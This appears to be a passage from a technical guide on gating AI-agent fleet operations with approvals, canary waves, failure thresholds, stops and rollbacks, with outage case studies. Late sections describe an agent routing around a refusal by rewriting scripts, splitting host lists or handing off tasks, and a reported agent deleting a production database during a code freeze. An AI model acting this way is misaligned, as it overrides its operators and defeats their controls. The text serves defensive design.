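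Even this comparison can't detect small effects in a fleet of ordinary size. Suppose a script raises the hourly failure rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the organisation would need about 2,300 canaries and as many untouched hosts, but the list in the example has only 2,000 hosts in total.

### What canaries miss

Some harm appears only after the canary run has ended. If a month-end report needs the files that the clean-up deleted on the 5th, all 20 canaries will look healthy for more than three weeks. An attacker can also write a script that does nothing until a date after the last wave. A longer bake time helps with faults that take hours to appear, but few organisations can wait a month between stages.

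Other harm depends on how many hosts change at once. Suppose the clean-up also deletes each server's copy of the product catalogue, so the server has to download a new one from a central machine that can serve 200 servers at a time. The 20 canaries download theirs without difficulty, but a wave of 800 overloads the central machine. Choosing the canaries more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because no single server has a fault.

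A canary can also lose data without any sign of trouble. If the script deletes customer files that someone stored in the temporary folder by mistake, the server keeps working, responds as quickly as before and has more free space, as intended. If the organisation has a list of files it must keep, it can look for such losses by checking the deleted files against that list.

Limiting the number of hosts a script runs on does little against a leak. Google's calculation of the risk from canaries covers availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks. If a script sends a file of customer records to a public web address, stopping after the first canary doesn't bring the records back. If the file contains a password that works on every server, whoever finds it can get into all 2,000, including the 1,980 on which the script never ran.

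## Setting the size and timing of the waves

If the 20 canaries stay healthy, the executor sends the clean-up script to the other 1,980 servers in four waves. Some faults get past the canaries. The size of the waves and the time between them determine how many servers those faults reach.

### How many hosts a fault can reach

Once a wave begins, all its hosts usually run the script within minutes. A faulty operation therefore runs on roughly all the hosts in the stages that begin before the executor stops it.

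The example has stages of 20, 80, 300, 800 and 800 hosts. Suppose the script damages every server it runs on, and the executor stops the operation 45 minutes after the canaries start. If a new stage begins every 30 minutes, wave 1 is under way and the script has run on 100 hosts. If a new stage begins every 60 minutes, it has run on only the 20 canaries. Without waves, Run Command would have run the script on all 2,000 hosts in about the first seven minutes.

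| Time from first run to stop | A stage every 30 minutes | A stage every 60 minutes | No waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 100 hosts | 20 hosts | 2,000 hosts |
| 75 minutes | 400 hosts | 100 hosts | 2,000 hosts |
| 150 minutes | 2,000 hosts | 400 hosts | 2,000 hosts |

With the longer interval, the last wave starts four hours after the canaries instead of two, which hardly matters for a disk clean-up.

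An alarm alone doesn't stop the operation. Atlassian needed 67 minutes to trace its first customer complaint to the script. An automatic failure threshold removes most of this delay, because the executor can stop before anyone knows the cause.

The calculation changes if the vulnerable hosts come late in the plan. Suppose the script breaks every server in a second data center, which has 400 of the servers, with 300 in wave 3 and 100 in wave 4. The first three stages are healthy, but they include none of those 400 servers and so provide no evidence about them. With hourly stages, the first server breaks three hours into the operation. If the executor stops 45 minutes later, the script has touched 1,200 hosts and broken 300. With a stage every 30 minutes, wave 4 starts before the executor stops, and all 400 break.

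This can happen in plans that save the most important machines for last. Microsoft's *Windows Autopatch groups overview* describes a service that updates Windows computers in groups called rings. The default arrangement has five rings, and Microsoft intends the last one for specialised devices and executives' computers. Updating these last gives administrators a chance to find faults on other computers first, but a fault that affects only specialised devices first appears in that ring.

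Drawing canaries from each type of host helps, and the gate can also limit growth separately for each type. For example, a wave could contain at most four times as many hosts of a type as have already run the script successfully. With four canaries in the second data center, wave 1 could include at most 16 of its servers and wave 2 at most 80.

### Equal and growing waves

An organisation could also make every stage the same size. The following plans all cover 2,000 hosts, with an hour between stages.

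| Plan | Last stage starts after | Hosts touched if the stop comes after 45 minutes | Hosts touched if the stop comes after 90 minutes | Largest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing: 20, 80, 300, 800, 800 | 4 hours | 20 | 100 | 800 |
| 5 stages of 400 | 4 hours | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 20 stages of 100 | 19 hours | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 stages of 20 | 99 hours | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The growing plan takes as long as the plan with five equal stages, but a fault that shows quickly harms 20 hosts instead of 400. However, a fault that first appears late can break up to 800 hosts in a single stage. A hundred small stages give the best protection against both kinds of fault, but they take more than four days, and some disks may fill up before then.

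Each wave can reasonably be larger than the last because every healthy stage lowers the likely upper limit on the fault rate. If 20 hosts stay healthy, the rate is probably below 14%, and even at 14% the fault would break about 11 of the 80 hosts in wave 1. After 100 healthy hosts the limit falls to 3%, or about nine of the 300 hosts in wave 2. After 400 it falls to 0.75%, or six of the 800 in wave 3. The number of hosts likely to break therefore does not rise as the waves grow. This holds only if the hosts are chosen at random and the fault appears before the next wave starts.

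Growing waves also suit large fleets. If the first wave covers 20 hosts and each later wave brings the total to five times the previous total, a fleet of 2,000 hosts needs four waves and a fleet of 20,000 needs six. With equal waves of 20 hosts, the larger fleet would need 1,000 waves.

Equal waves make sense when a change isn't urgent and each failure does a lot of damage. Microsoft's *Deploy a feature update using Windows Autopatch* gives an example of offering a new version of Windows to 100 more devices every seven days. At that pace, the last of 2,000 devices gets the offer 19 weeks after the first. That may be fine for a new version of Windows, but a security fix on that schedule would leave some devices open to attack for months.

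### Limits by site and by service

A wave limit can be a number of hosts or a percentage of the list. A limit of 800 hosts doesn't restrict a company that has only 800 servers. In a fleet of 100,000, a limit of 1% still allows 1,000 hosts, which may be more than the staff can repair in a day. The gate should therefore apply whichever limit is smaller.

The location and role of the hosts in a wave also matter. If a wave includes every server at one site, a fault can cut off all the users who depend on that site. Limiting each wave to half the servers at a site leaves the other half to serve those users.

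Small services need their own limit. Suppose 100 of the organisation's services each run on three of the 2,000 servers, and the gate assigns servers to waves at random. The chance that all three copies of a service fall into wave 3 is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Wave 3 will therefore contain every copy of about six services, and wave 4 will contain every copy of about six others. A script that restarts the servers may take those services down even if it has no faults.

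AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes an outage caused by removing too many servers from the same systems. No AI agent was involved. On 28 February 2017, an engineer investigating a slow billing system for S3, AWS's storage service, followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one of the inputs incorrectly. The command removed a larger set, including servers that supported the index of all stored objects in the region and the system that allocates new storage.

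Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. AWS had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years, and the restart took longer than expected. Customers could not read their files for almost three hours, and S3 was back to normal after four hours and 17 minutes. Other AWS services that store data in S3 failed too.

AWS then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly, which gives people time to notice a mistake. The tool also now blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity, which limits the damage even if nobody notices. AWS says this will prevent an incorrect input from causing a similar event. That is plausible because the check doesn't depend on what the engineer meant to type, but the tool needs accurate information about which systems each server supports.

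The executor can apply the same rule to the clean-up. Before each wave, it counts the healthy copies of each service outside the wave and holds hosts back if too few copies would remain. It has to count then because a copy that was healthy when Lindqvist signed may have failed since.

### The steps of a wave

The executor repeats the same steps for the canaries and for each wave:

```
for n in 1 to 5:                        # stage 1 is the canaries
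    wave = hosts of stage n that are still in the fleet
    stop if wave breaks a limit on count, share, site or service
    check the approval                  # signature, hashes, expiry
    send the script to at most 50 hosts at a time
        stop if failures so far > allowed_failures[n]
    wait for the bake time              # starts when the last host finishes
    failed = hosts with an error, a failed health check or no report
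    stop if number of failed hosts > allowed_failures[n]
write the outcome
```

The concurrency limit of 50 hosts protects the hosts within a wave, whereas the bake time protects those in later waves. Under the approval record for the clean-up, a wave stops when more than 1% of its hosts fail, which in wave 3, with 800 hosts, means at the ninth failure. By then, up to 49 other hosts may be running the script, so an error that breaks each host immediately can break at most 58 hosts, compared with all 800 if the executor sent the script to them all at once.

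A low concurrency limit makes a wave take longer. At 50 hosts at a time, a script that takes ten seconds per host finishes on 800 hosts in under three minutes, but one that takes five minutes per host needs 80 minutes. If the executor started a new wave every hour, wave 4 would begin before wave 3 had finished. The bake time should therefore start when the last host finishes.

The 1% threshold for waves can cause false alarms, just as the canary rule can. If 1% of hosts fail a health check in an ordinary hour, wave 1 has a 55% chance of at least one failure even when the script is harmless, and one failure among its 80 hosts already exceeds the threshold. With a 3% threshold, the operation would stop at the third failure, and wave 1 would raise a false alarm only about 5% of the time. But up to 24 hosts in wave 3 could then fail without stopping the operation. Comparing the wave with untouched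 hosts, as for the canaries, reduces this trade-off between false alarms and missed failures as long as enough untouched hosts remain.

### Settings in existing tools

AWS's Run Command has a concurrency limit and an error limit, but no setting for separate waves with a wait between them. The error limit is zero by default, so the tool stops sending the command after the first error. AWS Automation, a related tool for multi-step procedures, adds hosts more cautiously. According to AWS's *Control automations at scale*, it waits for the first host to finish, not just acknowledge the command, before starting on two more.

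According to their documentation, Run Command stops at the sixth error and Automation at the fifth when each has 50 hosts and an error limit of 10%. An organisation should therefore test its thresholds with a harmless script that fails on a known number of hosts.

Ansible, an open-source tool for configuring servers, has real waves, which it calls batches. According to Ansible's *Controlling playbook execution*, the `serial` setting accepts a number, a percentage or a list of sizes, and Ansible repeats the last size until no hosts remain. Two lines therefore describe most of the plan in the example:

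```
serial: [20, 80, 300, 800]
max_fail_percentage: 1
```

Ansible processes hosts in inventory order by default, so the canaries have to be listed first. It starts each batch as soon as the previous one finishes, so the operator has to add the bake time as a separate step.

The second line sets the failure threshold. Ansible's *Error handling in playbooks* explains that the percentage applies to each batch and that Ansible stops only when failures exceed it. To stop when two hosts in a batch of four fail, an operator has to enter 49, not 50. Without a threshold, Ansible drops the hosts that fail and continues with the rest. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is it possible to avoid aborting a play*, it does stop if every host in a batch fails. A script that breaks 799 of the 800 servers in a batch could therefore continue to the next batch.

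Windows update rings follow a fixed schedule. Microsoft's default policy, in a version that seems to date from about 2024, makes monthly updates available to the five rings 0, 1, 6, 9 and 11 days after release. Organisations can define up to 15 rings by department, branch office or percentage of devices. The ring settings that Microsoft lists cover delays, deadlines and restarts. None of these depends on how the update went in the previous ring, so someone has to notice a problem and pause the update.

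Administrators can add a rule that automatically pauses the rollout of a new Windows version when a threshold is reached. Microsoft's *Manage monitoring rules using Windows Autopatch* gives an example in which the rollout pauses when 5% of devices have gone back to the old version. To resume it, an administrator can raise the threshold to 10% or delete the rule. That may be right after a false alarm, but someone in a hurry can do it without investigating. In the clean-up, the thresholds are part of the signed record, so changing them requires a new approval.

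Vendors can also remove these features. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it would remove gradual rollouts for new Windows versions from Autopatch, then reinstated them in February 2026 after customers objected, according to itelio's *Feature Update*. An organisation that relies on a product's wave settings for safety should check that they still work.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

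Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. On 18 November 2025, many of those sites displayed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) attributes the failure to a change in database permissions that it was introducing gradually. No AI agent took part, although a file affected by the change feeds a machine-learning model that distinguishes bots from people.

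Every five minutes, a query on a group of database servers produced this file, and Cloudflare sent it to every machine in its network. On servers with the new permissions, the query returned duplicate rows and the file doubled in size. The file then exceeded a 200-entry limit in the software that handles web traffic, and the software crashed.

Cloudflare was changing the database servers in stages, but the servers' output went to the whole network at once, so a single updated server could produce a bad file for every machine. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the file was good or bad depending on which server ran the query. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

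An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, but Cloudflare did not stop the bad files until almost three hours after those errors. Any wave plan with hourly stages that relied on people to find the cause would have started two more stages in that time.

A limit on the number of hosts an operation touches can fail on any fleet. If 2,000 servers take their settings from one central machine, a script that runs only on that machine counts as touching one host but can break all 2,000 servers. The gate should count such an operation as reaching 2,000 hosts, and the central machine should release its new settings in waves.

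Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the changes that followed this outage and a second one on 5 December 2025. In the December outage, 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network failed for about 25 minutes after the company rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Cloudflare already released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, but configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds.

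Most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes now go through similar stages. Each team defines what counts as failure, how long to wait and what to do if a stage fails. After a failure, the system automatically returns to the old version. Cloudflare has also divided one of its main services into separate parts for different groups of customers. Changes reach free customers first, and the most critical parts get them last and more slowly. Free customers may use different features from large companies, so the early stages may not reveal every fault.

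Cloudflare predicts that if the bot file were unreadable today, its machines would keep using the old one, and the fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The two protections don't depend on each other, so a machine that rejects a bad file is safe even if the file reaches every machine at once.

### One approval or one for each wave

In the example, Lindqvist approves all five stages together. An organisation could instead require someone to confirm each expansion. AWS Automation supports this with actions that wait for an approval, for a set time or for someone to resume the procedure.

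A person who confirms wave 2 knows more than Lindqvist did at the start, because the script has already run on 100 production servers. They can compare the freed disk space with the forecast and check whether the help desk has received unusual complaints. A failure threshold covers only the problems someone anticipated.

Four extra confirmations per operation would give an organisation with 1,000 operations a year 4,000 more requests to answer. Nearly all would follow healthy results, so they would add to approval fatigue. If each reply took 20 minutes to arrive, an operation would take 80 minutes longer. Some changes also cause trouble while half complete, for example when servers with old and new settings have to work together.

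For an operation like the clean-up, one confirmation after wave 1 is a sensible compromise. By then there are results from 100 hosts, and 95% of the list is still untouched. The executor can use the thresholds to decide whether to run each later wave, unless an action is so destructive that a person should review each expansion. If nobody confirms, the operation should wait and eventually expire instead of continuing.

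### Splitting one operation into many

Suppose an organisation requires waves only for operations on more than 100 hosts. An agent can avoid the rule by submitting 20 proposals for 100 hosts each. It may do this unintentionally, by reading the inventory 100 hosts at a time and proposing a clean-up for each page. Each request looks modest to an approver, but if all 20 are approved, the script reaches 2,000 hosts within minutes.

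Splitting also weakens the limits inside the tools. Run Command applies its concurrency and error limits to each command separately. At the default settings, one command can break at most about 50 hosts before it stops. Twenty commands running simultaneously can break up to 1,000, because each counts only its own errors.

The gate should therefore add up the hosts in related operations before it applies a limit. It could count the hosts on which the same script has run in the past 24 hours, but changing one character gives a script a new hash, so the gate also needs to count by requester and by service. It also needs a fleet-wide limit across all operations, such as 800 changed hosts an hour. Urgent repairs may need an exemption from the fleet-wide limit. Where several operations use the same script, the executor should count their failures together and stop all of them at once.

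### Approval and waves together

Approval makes it less likely that a harmful operation runs at all, and waves reduce the number of hosts it touches if it does. If *q* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *c* the share of those that approvers catch, and *H* the number of hosts touched before the stop, then

expected hosts harmed per operation = *q*(1 − *c*)*H*.

Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment (13.6%) and from the best approval screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues (75.8%) then give the following averages:

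| Share of harmful proposals caught | No waves (*H* = 2,000) | Stop after wave 1 begins (*H* = 100) | Stop during the canary stage (*H* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no approval) | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 13.6% | 17 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 75.8% | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, waves alone leave fewer harmed hosts on average than approval alone, even at the higher of the two catch rates. Approvers would have to catch 95% of harmful proposals to match a reduction from 2,000 hosts to 100. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives a catch rate between those in the table, based on 40,000 plays of a game. Without waves, a rate of two-thirds would leave an average of 6.7 harmed hosts per operation.

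An average of 17 harmed hosts per operation means that fewer than 1% of operations harm all 2,000 hosts and the rest harm none. The formula assumes that a harmful script damages every host it touches, that each operation has a list of 2,000 hosts, and that the executor can stop the operation. None of the catch rates comes from fleet operations. Approvers may also become less careful if they expect the canaries to catch what they miss.

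The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the faults approvers miss show up as quickly as those they catch. Suppose half of the harmful proposals are obvious: approvers catch 90% of them, and the canaries expose the rest at 20 hosts. The other half are subtle, so approvers catch only 10%, and the rest reach all 2,000 hosts before anyone notices. The average catch rate is 50% and the average *H* is 1,010, so the formula gives about five harmed hosts per operation, while calculating the two halves separately and adding them gives about nine.

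If the clean-up silently deletes customer files that someone stored in the temporary folder, no server fails and the executor never stops. *H* is then 2,000 under every plan in this section, and an approver who notices the problem beforehand can prevent more harm than any choice of wave sizes.

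## Stopping an operation and undoing its effects

Small waves limit the damage only if the executor can stop the operation. Suppose the clean-up reaches wave 3 at 13:10, and a minute later an engineer discovers that the script is deleting customer files. The script runs on 50 hosts at a time and takes ten seconds on each, so 700 servers have finished by then, including the 400 from earlier stages. Another 50 are running the script, 450 are waiting their turn, and the 800 in wave 4 have received nothing. People use "abort" for four different steps, and each applies to different servers.

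| Step | Servers concerned at 13:11 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send no further waves | 800 in wave 4 | Very little |
| Cancel queued commands | 450 waiting in wave 3 | The cancellation comes too late or misses an offline server |
| Interrupt running commands | 50 | The script keeps running, or leaves the server half changed |
| Restore changed hosts | 700 that have finished, plus up to 50 that are half changed | No backup exists, or the restoring script does new damage |

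### What each step involves

To hold back wave 4, the executor marks operation 1147 as stopped in its own records and starts no more stages. It doesn't have to contact any server, so this works even if the network has failed.

According to AWS's *Canceling a command*, a user can try to cancel a pending or running command in Run Command, but AWS can't guarantee that it will stop. A server that is offline may also come back half an hour later and run the script when everyone thinks the operation is over. Run Command gives up on such servers after a time limit. *Understanding command statuses* gives the default as 70 minutes in one place and two hours in another, so it is safer to set the limit explicitly.

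Other tools wait much longer. If an administrator wipes an offline device through Intune, the wipe stays pending until the device's management certificate expires, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshooting device actions in Intune*. The certificate lasts a year, so a laptop switched on after seven months in a cupboard could lose all its data. In *can I cancel pending action in Endpoint manager windows 10 device*, a post on a Microsoft forum, neazm-6016 (2023) asked how to stop the pending wipe of a laptop whose owner had found it. Another administrator asked Microsoft for a way to revoke wipes or let them time out. Microsoft referred the administrator to its feedback portal and recommended requiring approval by a second administrator. Queuing a harmless action to replace the wipe doesn't work, because Intune ignores a device's other actions while a wipe is pending. Ivanti's *Cancel Wipe*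 describes a management tool that can try to withdraw a wipe from some Apple devices before they check in.

An organisation that writes its own host software can avoid the problem by having each host check with the executor, just before running a script, that the operation is still active. If the host gets no answer, it does not run the script.

Interrupting a running script can leave a host in a state that nobody planned. For example, if a script stops an application, deletes its old files and starts it again, an interruption after the deletion leaves the application down. It is usually better to stop a script at once if it is deleting the wrong data. A firmware update, which replaces the software inside a hardware component, should usually run to the end, because a partial update may leave the component unusable. The requester should state in the approval record whether to interrupt the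 operation or let it finish, so that the engineer doesn't have to decide while the operation is running.

Wipes can also get stuck halfway. Microsoft warns that Intune's option to keep wiping a device even if it loses power may prevent some Windows 10 devices from starting again. Microsoft also says that if a company's settings block factory resets on its managed Samsung phones, a wiped phone loses contact with Intune and can't complete the reset. Someone then has to repair the device by hand because Intune can't reach it.

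Restoring servers is a new operation with its own risks, because it needs a new script and a new host list. The list should contain the 750 servers that the clean-up touched. If it contains all 2,000, the script may overwrite good files on the other 1,250. Even on the right servers, restoring a copy of the disk from 10:00 discards everything customers have saved since then. The restoring script therefore needs approval, canaries and waves too. To save time, Lindqvist can approve it together with the clean-up, after the team has cleaned and restored a few test servers and compared the files. But a script prepared in advance can reverse only the changes its author expected.

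### Who may stop an operation

Any operator should be able to stop an operation without approval. In wave 3 the script reaches about 300 servers a minute, so if the engineer has to wait two minutes for a colleague's approval, the script will have run on all 800.

A needless stop also takes little staff time compared with a missed one. Suppose it takes two hours, while repairing the 800 servers in wave 4 would take 15 minutes each, or 200 hours. Stopping before wave 4 is then worthwhile if the chance that the script is harmful exceeds about 1%. An engineer with a vague suspicion should stop the operation, but won't if they have to justify the suspicion to a manager first.

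This authority should cover holding back waves, cancelling queued commands and taking whatever action the record specifies for running commands. Restoring hosts and resuming the operation both change hosts again, so they need approval.

Stopping an operation can also do harm. An attacker with an operator's account could keep stopping an urgent security update, so the organisation needs a log of stops to notice this and remove the account's right to stop operations. If a stop leaves 1,200 servers with a new key for communicating with each other and 800 with the old one, the two groups can't communicate. Such an operation should begin by making every server accept both keys, so that it can stop at any later point without cutting off communication.

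The executor stops automatically at the failure threshold because people can overlook warnings. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares uncontrollably, and the firm lost more than $460 million. No AI agent was involved. Before the markets opened that day, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

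The executor should also stop when it loses monitoring data. Run Command's own error limit doesn't cover this case. If a server never sends a final reply, for instance because the script has crashed it, AWS records a delivery timeout, which doesn't count towards the limit. A script could therefore crash almost every server without adding to the error count, and Run Command can report the whole command as a success if at least one server succeeds while the others time out. The executor should pause even if only the monitoring system has failed, because it could no longer detect a fault in the next wave.

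The expiry time stops an operation that everyone has forgotten. Operation 1147 expires at 18:00, so if it pauses at 13:11 and nobody decides what to do, wave 4 can't start the next morning. Commands queued for offline hosts need the same expiry time, or they could still run after the approval expires.

### Designs that make undoing easier

A repeatable script has the same result whether it runs once or twice. "Set the limit to 500" is repeatable, but "raise the limit by 100" is not. After an interruption, an engineer can safely run a repeatable script on all 800 servers in a wave without first checking which ones finished. The clean-up isn't quite repeatable, because more files become 14 days old between runs. Replacing the age with a fixed cutoff date solves this. The organisation still needs other methods to restore deleted files, because repeating the script doesn't bring them back.

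A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment. It works well for configuration changes but less well for the clean-up, because a snapshot on the same disk keeps the deleted files' space occupied until someone removes the snapshot. Such a snapshot is also lost if the disk fails.

With quarantine, the script moves files to a separate folder and deletes them later, so it doesn't free any space at first. If a disk is 85% full and fills by one percentage point a day, the organisation can wait a week before deleting them. If a program needs one of the files during that week, it will fail, and an engineer can put the file back in seconds. But a month-end report that needs files quarantined on the 5th will fail only after they have been deleted. The final deletion should also go out in waves, because nobody can reverse it.

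An administrator can lock a lost laptop instead of wiping it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft previews remote lock for lost or stolen Windows devices* (2026) describes an Intune feature that signs out all users and hides the sign-in options until an administrator restores access. The data stays on the device, but the user's credentials still work on other devices, and a thief can start the laptop from a USB drive, which is why Microsoft recommends disk encryption. A mistaken lock is easier to undo than a mistaken wipe, but only while Intune works, because the laptop cannot be unlocked locally.

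### Changes that revert unless someone confirms them

Network engineers often change a router's configuration over the network it serves. A mistake can cut the engineer off, leaving them unable to send the command to reverse it. Juniper's *Activating a Junos Configuration but Requiring Confirmation* (2012) explains a feature of Juniper routers for this situation.

Suppose an engineer changes the traffic rules on a remote router and enters `commit confirmed 5`. The router checks the syntax, activates the new configuration and starts a five-minute timer. If everything works, the engineer enters `commit` to make the change permanent. If the new rules block the engineer's connection, the engineer can't confirm the change, and the router returns to the old configuration after five minutes. The timer defaults to ten minutes if the command doesn't include a number.

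The router needs no message to undo the change, so the undo works even when messages can't get through. But it also reverses good changes when the engineer forgets to confirm them. One engineer on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, described setting an egg timer for three minutes after every `commit confirmed 5`.

Programs can use the feature too, and according to Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, they can postpone the deadline for confirming a change as often as they like by repeating the request. An AI agent with this access could keep an unconfirmed change in force indefinitely, so the executor should set the deadline and the agent shouldn't be able to extend it.

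The same method works on a fleet. Suppose an operation changes the firewall rules, which determine who can connect to a server, on all 2,000 hosts:

```
on each host:
    save the current rules
    schedule a local job: restore them in 10 minutes
    apply the new rules

on the executor, 2 minutes later:
    open a new connection to the host
    if the connection and the health check succeed:
        cancel the scheduled job
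```

If the new rules shut out the executor, the scheduled job restores the 20 canaries ten minutes later, without anyone visiting a data center. The executor has to test its access with a new connection, because an existing connection may stay open even when the rules block new ones. The job also has to survive a restart, in case the change crashes the host.

A security measure can also end automatically. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* describes a preview feature that cuts a suspicious workstation off from the network and reconnects it after a set time. The workstation stays connected to Microsoft's security service, so analysts can release it earlier. Here the risk is that an intruder may still be on the machine when the isolation ends.

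Automatic reversal protects only against faults that appear before someone confirms the change, and only if the old state still exists. For example, a timer can restore firewall rules from a saved copy, but not a deleted file that nobody copied.

### What cannot be undone

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for agents that modify their own prompts and tools. It notes that a rollback restores a configuration but can't reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. Several common remote actions have effects that a rollback can't reverse.

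After a wipe without a backup, an organisation can reinstall the system but not recover the data. Lindqvist's approval screen showed a warning that the temporary files had no backup, so the fourth step of the abort isn't available for the 750 servers in the example.

If a script publishes customer records, the organisation can take down the copy it controls and warn the customers, but it can't reliably find out who else has a copy.

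Revoking a key is often permanent too. The organisation can issue a new one, but every program that used the old key needs the replacement. If the executor used the old key to connect to the servers, it can't deliver the replacement. Destroying the only copy of an encryption key makes the data encrypted with it permanently unreadable.

A message also can't be undone once people have read it. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency mistakenly warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile, in an incident that didn't involve AI. According to a timeline published by All Hawaii News, the agency issued a cancellation at 8:12, which stopped the systems from sending the alert again but didn't tell people who had already received it that it was false. MPR News (2018) reported that the correction went out through the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. According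 to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, one person could send an alert alone, and the agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false one. A prepared correction would have shortened the panic but couldn't have prevented it.

When an action can't be undone, approval and small first waves have to limit the damage instead. The first wave can be smaller than usual. A wipe of 200 retired laptops could begin with one, then five, then 20, so that a fault affecting every laptop destroys the data on only one. If the list includes ten laptops still in use, wiping the first one probably won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to check the list itself. Small waves help even less against a leak, so approval has to provide most of the protection there.

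### An AI agent that tries another route

When Lindqvist refuses the clean-up, the agent still has Osei's instruction to free up space. It may rewrite the script, divide the host list, make the change through the configuration system or pass the task to another agent. This needn't involve bad intent. It may be treating the refusal as a technical obstacle, much as an engineer tries another tool when one is unavailable, which is welcome in most work.

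A clear reply makes this less likely. "Refused: the folder contains customer files; change nothing on these servers until Osei has checked them" is harder to misread than "error 403". But the model may still disregard it. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes a case in which Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a production database during a "code freeze", a ban on changes. The user had reportedly repeated instructions 11 times in capital letters. The account is second-hand, and one incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way. But the paper points out that the agent could reach the production system directly, and that access mattered more than the wording of the ban.

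A stop therefore has to revoke the executor's permission to act, rather than only instruct the model. In the example, the engineer could place a hold on the 2,000 servers, so that the executor refuses any operation that includes one of them until a person lifts the hold. The hold also blocks a rewritten script, a divided server list or a second agent's proposal, any of which could get past a rule that blocks only operation 1147.

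The hold works as long as the agent can reach the servers only through the executor. If the agent may have obtained credentials, or the executor itself is faulty, the engineer has to disable the accounts on the servers or in the identity system. Disabling an account doesn't always end its open sessions. For example, Microsoft says people may still be able to sign in to Office apps on a device that an administrator has retired from Intune, because retiring it doesn't revoke access tokens, the temporary passes that apps use. The engineer has to revoke those separately, and also look for scheduled jobs the agent left behind, which will run even after the agent stops.

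Disabling the executor's account also removes the usual means of repairing the servers. The organisation should therefore keep a separate recovery account that no agent can use.

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours on 4 October 2021. No AI agent was involved. Facebook (2021) published an explanation the day after the outage.

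During routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects Facebook's data centers. The command instead took down every backbone connection. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug. The company has not disclosed the command or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman referred to the published explanation.

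A safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If a site loses contact with the data centers, it stops announcing its DNS servers to the internet, so that users go to a healthy site instead. On 4 October every site lost contact and stopped announcing its DNS servers, so nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the DNS servers were still running.

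The engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the normal network. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for emergencies, was down too, and Facebook doesn't explain why. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where strict physical security delayed them and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

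Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts during the outage, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. So Facebook brought its services back gradually. It relied on experience from "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a data center or a whole region offline, though it had never run a drill for the loss of the backbone.

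If the change had been set to revert unless someone confirmed it, the outage might have ended within minutes, because each router could have restored its old configuration without using the network. This is uncertain, since outsiders don't know what the command did.

### An independent channel and regular tests

Engineers must be able to stop an operation without relying on the systems it might break. To stop it, an engineer may need the office network, DNS, the sign-in system and the executor's web page. If the operation breaks the sign-in servers, the engineer can't sign in to stop it. The organisation should list these dependencies and provide a second way to stop the executor, for example from a console on a separate network that uses IP addresses and a local account.

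Dependencies between services are easy to overlook. Meta (2026) describes a signal used to shut down services when a region lost power. The signal also shut down the control services that sent it, so some other services never received it. Meta now lets the control services ignore such signals. It also tests for services that depend on each other to start, and keeps a recovery kit for restarting its control system if the tests miss such a loop.

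Meta tested its recovery from a sudden power loss in stages, starting with regions not yet in use and replicas of production regions, then moving to its smallest production regions and finally to large ones. A company with 2,000 servers can run a smaller version of this test. Every few months, it could send a harmless script to 300 servers, leave a few offline, cut off the monitoring data, order a stop halfway through, and count how many servers start the script after the order. At five servers a second, a stop that takes 30 seconds to work lets another 150 servers start. When the offline servers come back the next day, they should not run the script. At least one test should take place with the normal network disconnected, because an emergency channel can fail too, as Facebook's did.

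An extra way into the fleet also gives attackers another target. Facebook considered its strict security worth the slower recovery. An organisation can largely avoid this trade-off when stopping operations by creating an emergency credential that can halt them but can't start them or run commands. Someone who steals it can delay the clean-up but can't use it to delete files. The recovery account is more dangerous because it can change servers, so using it should require two people.

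## The cost of approval, and which operations can do without it

Any single operator can stop the disk clean-up, but nobody can start it until Lindqvist has signed the proposal. That is a minor delay compared with the damage a bad deletion could do on 2,000 servers. But agents also restart single services, change log settings and disconnect suspicious laptops, and an organisation that requires approval for all these actions will soon run short of approvers.

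### More requests than approvers can read

An organisation with 1,000 proposals a year gets about four per working day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 40 minutes a day. If its agents also need approval for every small job, the number might rise to 120 a day. Three engineers who can each spare two hours a day would then have an average of three minutes for each review.

| Requests per day | Minutes per review | Hours needed | Hours available |
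|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 36 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 120 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
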